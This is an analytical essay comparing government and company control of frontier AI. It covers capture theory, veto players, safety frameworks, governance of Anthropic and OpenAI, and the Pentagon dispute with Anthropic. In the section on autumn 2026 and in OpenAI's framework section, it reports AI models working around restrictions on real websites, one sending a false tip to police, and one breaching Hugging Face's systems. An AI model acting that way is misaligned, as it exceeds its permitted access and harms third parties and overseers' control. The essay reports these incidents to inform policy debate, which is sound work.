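# Government intervention and company control in AI safety, and the problem of competing political actors

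## What is being compared, and who the actors are

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems behave in ways their makers did not intend. Much of that work is technical, but some of it concerns who decides how a company trains a powerful model, who checks the model, and who may use it. A few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These frontier developers still make most decisions about their own models. Governments have begun to make some, and people who worry about AI disagree about whether governments should make more.

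Suppose a developer tests a finished model and discovers that it can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs hospitals. Criminals could use the model to shut hospitals down, but hospitals could also use it to find and repair the flaws first. Someone has to decide whether to release the model to everyone, to a list of vetted security teams, to the government alone, or to nobody. The developer's managers could decide by themselves under their safety framework, the rules a developer publishes about which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. A public official could decide instead. Usually the two share the decision, and most of the argument is about how much say each should have.

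### The range of state action

State action means any use of public power over AI, and it ranges from very mild to total. Voluntary pre-release testing is at the mild end. A developer agrees to let a government body examine a model before the public can use it, so officials learn what the model can do, but the developer still decides whether to release it. A disclosure duty legally requires developers to publish their safety frameworks or report accidents. Officials can fine developers that fail to do so, but the law does not let them stop a release. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until an official approves it.

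Export control lets officials decide which foreigners may have a model or the chips that run it. Compelled supply means the state orders a company to provide its product and sets some of the terms. In the United States, the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, lets the president put government orders ahead of others. Public ownership gives the state the most control, because the state holds the model and employs or contracts with the people who build it.

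The order is rough, since a lenient licence may trouble a company less than a sudden export ban on its best product. A country can also combine rungs. A private developer may submit to government tests, sell to the army and publish what a statute requires, all at the same time. Even a state-owned laboratory would probably buy its chips from private firms and hire much of its staff from them. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), proposed a deliberate mixture in which federally funded models would operate beside commercial ones, as a public postal service operates beside private couriers, so that companies would have to match the public model on price, quality and ethical practice. The comparison is therefore between mixtures like these, and "companies or government" is shorthand for it.

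### The case for each side, and five tests

The main case for leaving decisions with companies is that a developer's engineers trained the model and watched it fail, so they are better placed than anyone to tell a real danger from a quirk of the test. They can also withdraw a model in hours, while an agency may have to give notice, hear objections and defend its decision in court. A company has no police force, and customers who dislike its decisions can leave. But the company is judging a product it wants to sell. Its rivals may release first, and its investors lose money while it waits. Schneier complains that AI directed by billionaires and corporations tends to reflect their interests rather than the public's.

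The case for state control rests on legal authority. A law binds every developer, so a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one, and voters can remove the politicians who wrote it. Strong government control could also reduce the number of organisations able to build a dangerous model, and so the chance that one of them is reckless. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), observed that the state has one basic resource that even its mightiest citizens lack, the power to coerce. That power makes safety rules enforceable, but it also makes state control dangerous, because a government with the best models would already have an army, an intelligence service and a legal right to keep secrets. Leaders also change, and one president's promise to use the models carefully binds the next only weakly. Rival governments may see a national AI programme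 as a weapons programme and speed up their own.

Both cases are strong enough that general distrust of companies, or of politicians, settles nothing. Five tests make the comparison more exact.

The test of aims is whether the decision-maker gains or loses by being careful. A company that depends on new releases can fail this test, and so can a defence ministry that wants a weapon. Competence is the ability to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one and to act in time. Accountability depends on who can discover a bad decision and then overrule, sue or dismiss whoever made it. Restraint depends on whether anything stops a company from using its model to entrench a monopoly, or an agency from using the model against citizens or punishing a firm that has displeased it. Durability of commitments is the chance that a promise survives a change of president or owner, or a quarter of poor financial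 results.

The tests can conflict. An agency insulated from politics may keep its promises better than one that takes daily orders from a minister, but it may also be less accountable to voters.

### The actors in Washington

Most frontier developers are American, so the American government matters most to them. It consists of many bodies with separate powers. The table shows tendencies, and individual office-holders often depart from them.

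| Actor | What it tends to want | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| President and White House offices | A lead over rival countries, economic growth, credit with voters, no disaster during the term | Issue executive orders, direct agencies, appoint and dismiss many of their heads, sign or veto bills |
| Commerce Department | Strong American industry, sales abroad, workable technical standards | Test models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), write standards, restrict exports |
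| Pentagon | The best models for military use, on its own terms | Buy or refuse to buy, set contract terms, bar a supplier on security grounds |
| Intelligence agencies | Early warning of foreign capabilities, secrecy, models for their own analysts | Collect foreign intelligence, brief the president, examine models in classified settings |
| Congress | Re-election, protection for constituents, a say for each committee | Pass statutes, grant or withhold money, hold hearings, compel testimony |
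| States | Protection for residents, jobs and tax revenue | Pass and enforce their own laws, unless federal law overrides them (preemption) |
| Courts | Consistency with statute and the Constitution | Suspend or annul official acts, but only after somebody sues |

These roles overlap, and a president can rearrange some of them by announcement. In October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described Clayton as its leader and listed the groups it would consult, including consumers, religious organisations and the AI companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named a second head, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission,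 which polices unfair business practices. An intelligence chief and a consumer-protection official have very different habits in deciding what the public should know about a model.

Congress and the president both have a constitutional claim over what federal agencies do and often compete for control, as the political scientists Clinton, Lewis and Selin pointed out in 2014. An official at the Commerce Department may therefore face different demands from the White House and the congressional committee that funds the department.

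### How public decisions go wrong

A regulator can come to serve the companies it oversees. Scholars call this regulatory capture and usually trace the idea to Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the phrase does not appear in Stigler's article. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things that an industry may seek from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and help with fixing prices. Control over entry is often worth more to an industry than cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share of the money.

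Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the road. Limits were looser in states with many farm trucks, in states with good roads, and in states where trucks threatened the railways less because the average rail journey was long. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

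The equivalent worry about AI is that large developers will support a licence that they can afford and a start-up cannot. Such support does not prove capture, since an expensive safety test may keep out competitors and still be necessary. Stigler's generalisation was also too sweeping. Fifty years later, an essay in ProMarket listed five weaknesses of his article, the first being that it overclaims, but described it as still worth reading. Stigler did allow for regulation that plainly hurts an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but called it exceptional.

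Officials also fight each other when no company is involved. Graham Allison, a political scientist, gave the classic account of this in work on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In his model of bureaucratic politics, a government's action results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, and may not be what any of them intended. An official's opinion can largely be predicted from the official's post. For example, when the American armed services quarrelled over the B-36 bomber, an admiral called the aircraft a bad gamble and the Air Force secretary praised it.

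Agencies also shape what leaders think is possible. In the first week of the missile crisis, the Air Force treated the Soviet missiles in Cuba as mobile and planned for extensive bombing. Civilian experts reexamined this in the second week and found that moving the missiles would take six days. A president who relies on one agency's tests of an AI model could be in a similar position. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of Allison's models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation, so they are safer to use as a guide to where to look than as a source of predictions.

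*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their positions move further apart. It also becomes harder as the members of a collective player, such as a legislative chamber, become more united, because the other side can win over fewer of them. A British-style government with a single-party majority has one veto player, while presidential and federal systems have several. An American bill, for example, needs the approval of the House, the Senate and, in most cases, the president.

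*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, sets out the usual view that countries with many veto players are better able to commit to a policy but worse at adapting it. A statute on AI may therefore be slow to pass, out of date soon afterwards and hard to repeal. An executive order is easier to issue but also easier to cancel, since each takes only one signature.

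A developer that obeys the government then has to work out which part of the government to obey. Economists model this as one agent, who does the work, and several principals, who try to steer the agent. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, gave the example of a firm that answers to several levels of government, or to several agencies with different goals. Each principal announces its own rewards and penalties without consulting the others, and the agent responds to the total. If one agency's incentives to delay a model are worth $10 million to a developer, and another's incentives to deliver it quickly are worth $12 million, the two mostly cancel out and the developer has a net incentive of $2 million to hurry.

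Bernheim and Whinston found that separate principals generally do worse than united ones when hidden behaviour would cause losses even under united principals. If united principals could get the ideal action at the ideal cost, separate ones can too. AI oversight looks like the first case, because officials cannot easily see how a developer trained a model or how hard it searched for dangers.

Overseers can fail even when they all want the same thing. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) models two legislative bodies that can each pay to audit an agency, and whatever one learns, the other learns too. Suppose that an audit costs 6 and succeeds half the time, and that the truth is worth 10 to each body. One audit brings each body an expected benefit of 5, so their combined benefit of 10 exceeds the cost. But neither body will pay 6 to gain 5, so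 nobody audits. Gailmard also showed that better auditing tools can make oversight worse in some cases, because they make it more attractive to wait for someone else's results. Giving five committees a duty to oversee AI may therefore produce less oversight than giving it to one.

### What the number of decision-makers does to the odds

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which any one member can take a dangerous step without the others' consent. In one example, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. In these groups, every member wants the common good and makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the step is worth taking. The most optimistic member decides whether the group acts, so the group takes harmful steps too often even though no member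 is selfish or biased.

In their model the step has a true value V, and each of N members estimates V with a random error. If V is negative and each member has probability p of wrongly judging it positive, the chance that at least one member goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, if V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each member misjudges the step about 16 per cent of the time, and with four members the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half.

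The same mathematics applies in reverse when any member can veto a step. The most pessimistic member then decides the outcome, and the group rejects too many good ideas. Bostrom and colleagues propose that members discount their own judgement in such situations, by talking to the others first or by acting only when the case looks much better than break-even. Under one set of assumptions, the estimated value above which a member should act rises from 0 for a lone decision-maker to 0.54 for two members and 1 for four.

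Not everyone accepts that this is much of a curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that members who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it, which Bostrom and colleagues also say. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action, citing the original paper's concession that history does not clearly support its advice. Frontier developers know who their rivals are and could in principle allow for their own fallibility. That would mean raising their thresholds for acting, but competition gives each of them a reason to lower its threshold.

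Some invented numbers show how large these effects can be. Suppose five developers each have a model that ought to stay unreleased, and each releases it with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. Suppose a law against such releases needs five consents, each given with probability 0.8. It passes with probability 0.8^5, or 0.33. Finally, suppose three agencies can each take a drastic step alone, such as cutting off a supplier, and each does so with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9^3, or 0.27.

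All three results assume that the bodies decide independently, meaning that knowing one body's decision doesn't help predict another's. If their decisions are perfectly correlated, all the bodies decide alike and the group behaves like a single member.

| Event | Independent decisions | Perfectly correlated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five developers releases (0.2 each) | 0.67 | 0.2 |
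| All five bodies consent to a law (0.8 each) | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| At least one of three agencies acts alone (0.1 each) | 0.27 | 0.1 |

Reality presumably lies somewhere between the columns, since developers read the same research and run similar tests, and members of one party often vote together. If the five developers are equally likely to share a single judgement or to judge separately, the probability of at least one release is 0.44. But correlation also raises the risk that all five release, from about three in ten thousand when their decisions are independent to one in five when they are perfectly correlated, because they then all make the same mistake.

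Replacing five independent developers with one government project lowers the chance of at least one bad release only if the project's chance is below 0.67. A project as careful as each company would lower it to 0.2, while a project under military pressure to deploy could do worse than all five companies together. Requiring a testing body to approve every release could reduce the risk nearly as much without a government takeover. If that body wrongly approved a bad model one time in four, independently in each case, each developer's probability would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, and the chance of at least one bad release would fall from 0.67 to 0.23.

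## How far companies have restrained themselves

The example of the five developers assumed that each would wrongly release a dangerous model one time in five. Nobody knows the real figure, and it surely differs between companies. But frontier developers have published safety frameworks since 2023 and rewritten them several times, so there is now a record of what they promised and what they did when keeping a promise became a disadvantage.

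### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is mostly a list of if-then promises. The developer describes a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, and tests its models for signs of it. A model that has the ability has reached a threshold, and the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if that happens. These might be filters that block dangerous requests, or better protection for the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and which a thief would need to run a copy.

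An early example is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) adopted in September of that year. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would either substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeed at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

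Models gain abilities during training, so a test can come too late. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early. It planned to test each time effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods, had grown fourfold. It also aimed for a sixfold margin between the level that would trigger the test and the level it considered dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, the test would trigger at 100. A model that narrowly avoided triggering it at 99 would next be tested at 396, still well below 600. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down the weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

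In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict abilities with that much confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It had also finished a round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but the failure to establish the margin is more serious, because the margin was the main protection against overshooting.

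The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has staff draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead, then inform the board. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. Employees can report violations anonymously, and at least one executive outside the officer's chain of command can receive the reports. Still, the chief executive has the most say over whether a model is too dangerous and is also responsible for the company's revenue.

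### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also said that another company's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

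The next few versions kept this core commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But the company loosened some of the details. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the more likely danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters.

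Anthropic dropped the core of its safety promise in February 2026 and gave several reasons for the change (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. The research organisation RAND judged that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies. Anthropic chose to admit the problem and change the promise rather than define its higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to comply with them.

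Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. The company promises to delay a model on safety grounds in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that the catastrophic risk was contained. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and it would wait until it had matched them. Otherwise a pause is optional, although the company writes that it would "strongly consider" one.

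*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defended the change. It accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably, but argued that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy massive. The 2023 wording supports the critic, since a reader of its remark about other companies' models would not have guessed that those companies' behaviour could release Anthropic from its promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, also treats the rewrite as the policy's most significant update yet.

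Anthropic replaced the old promise partly with public goals on which it grades itself. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met at least one of these almost three months early, when it finished an automated system in October for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined.

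One threshold in the new policy is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly results from AI doing the research. If progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by about 81. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Meeting it calls for more work under the 2026 policy, including complete logs of AI development, research into stronger security and an outside review of the risk report. The 2023 policy would have required a stop if Anthropic had reached a new danger level before the safeguards were ready.

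Before the month was over, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and to improve alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what its makers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

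This was real restraint for a company eleven days past its stock market debut, but its managers could have chosen otherwise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that it is alone in the lead, and its promise to delay in that situation may never apply.

### OpenAI's framework under pressure

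The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management can accept or reject the advice.

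In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because OpenAI must wait for a rival to act and then explain itself, but OpenAI would still judge whether the conditions were met.

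In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused training for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which increases computing use by about 20 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and needed stronger safeguards.

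A fifth more computing is a serious expense at this scale, and no law forced OpenAI to put its largest run on hold. Yet the company admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its framework set a threshold for dangerous cyber ability but did not ensure that every model that might have that ability was monitored.

### How outsiders have scored the promises

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to let outsiders test models and to protect model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies on the eight commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights the average was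 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the scores measure how far the public can check whether companies kept their promises.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further and promised to publish frameworks that set risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries with long experience of dangerous technology. Scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Most of the frameworks did not specify the capability level at which the company would stop development,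 although this was a central part of what the companies had agreed to in Seoul.

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. An independent panel graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using US university grades from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points).

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
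|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and a less worried organisation might have chosen other indicators, so its ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than their letter grades. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers the risk of people losing control of AI.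 The other situation in which Anthropic promises to delay is if it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors have contained catastrophic risk. These findings make it hard to imagine Anthropic having that evidence soon.

### Who can overrule the managers

Anthropic's filing of October 2026, ahead of its sale of shares to the public, set out who controls the company. According to Fortune's report that month, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. On almost every other matter, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share owned by their company. On those matters, they could outvote all other shareholders combined, whether the others wanted riskier releases or more caution.

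The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing this vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Recent versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy also let the trust demand an outside review of a risk report, and require it to approve the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve. These checks are useful, but the trust's strongest power is still to replace directors, which is slow.

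On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused him of not being consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, most likely for Microsoft, the largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they risked losing most of the company's staff if they held to their decision.

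In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to oppose it if OpenAI met certain conditions.

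On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI's corporation may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the non-profit can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow, and the committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board. The committee can therefore restrain the company more directly than Anthropic's trust can. The two attorneys general are entitled to notice of major changes in governance, so they have a continuing interest in whether this arrangement works. However, most members of the non-profit's board also sit on the corporation's board, so the two boards are not very independent of each other.

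### What came out in autumn 2026

Outsiders usually learn about a model's misbehaviour during development only if the developer tells them. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

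In one case in July, a model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The site's operators marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little damage. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The European Commission has since taken an interest in the wider set of incidents. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a report that embarrassed it. But a company that takes two months to detect and report what its own model sent to the police cannot be relied on to warn promptly of something worse, however honest it is.

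On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

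Outsiders cannot tell without the messages whether the researchers disclosed something they should have protected. A developer has good reasons to guard some information, including details that would help a thief steal its models. But outside evaluators depend on what employees feel free to tell them, and OpenAI alone decided what its employees could share. Even if the company was right about all three researchers, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

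### What happens when one developer stops

Companies mainly reply that a developer that stops alone may make matters worse. Anthropic argues in its current policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the positive case, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He thinks this works best for the leading company, so a developer that fell behind would lose some of its influence. He considers a general halt infeasible, and also undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the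 benefits are large.

In the example of the five developers, the effect of one stopping depends heavily on how its rivals react. If the other four carry on as before, the chance of at least one bad release falls from 0.67 to 1 − 0.8^4, or 0.59. But if they become less careful, so that each has a 0.25 chance of a bad release instead of 0.2, the total rises to 0.68, slightly worse than if nobody had stopped. The break-even point is about 0.24. A lone stop therefore helps only modestly at best, and a fairly small loss of influence could cancel the benefit. This calculation counts only the chance of a bad release and leaves out the possibility that the developer that stopped had the most dangerous model.

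The companies' argument would have more support if a developer had slowed down and its rivals had then weakened their safeguards, hired away its researchers or taken its customers. Anthropic has no such case, and concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The argument would be weaker if a developer delayed, kept its staff and customers, and remained among the leading developers, or if rivals copied the delay.

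There is a little evidence of this second kind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's first one within months of its release, when Anthropic's promise to pause was still unconditional. Anthropic's shares also rose by about 7 per cent at the opening after it announced the six-week delay. The share price is weak evidence, though, because Nolan noted rumours that same weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which might also have raised the price, and because six weeks is too short to show whether a long pause would be ruinous.

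Anthropic's proposals give some idea of how much competition reduces caution. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try a 14-day wait when acting alone.

Developers could also agree to pause together when a model crosses a safety threshold, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists among the useful forms of cooperation. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like an illegal cartel, and fear of antitrust law may deter companies even where the law would permit the agreement. Felstead therefore wants Congress or the competition agencies to specify which safety agreements are lawful, which would mean that companies needed the government's help even to restrain themselves together.

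## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer can restrict how its customers use its models. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, refused to accept such restrictions from Anthropic. It wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow two uses. Within days the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and military contractor.

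### How the contract broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than it gave commercial customers, and allowed them to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human deciding to.

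Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition, so it relied on the Pentagon's promise to obey the contract. It could not see what military users asked Claude to do, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records and shopping histories, and an AI could combine them into profiles of millions of people, a task human analysts would never have had time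 for.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from some or all government systems on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

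Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation in his own post and added that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer questions from airline customers.

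Several agencies cut off access to Claude the same day, and others followed within the week. Michael's four-page justification is dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day.

### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar purposes. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain the decision to Congress. Anthropic could challenge its designation under this section in an ordinary federal trial court.

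Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk also starts with sabotage, but extends to anyone who would "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its operation. A supplier normally receives notice and a chance to respond, although the government can act first if national security is urgently at stake. Challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. A company has 60 days to file one (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

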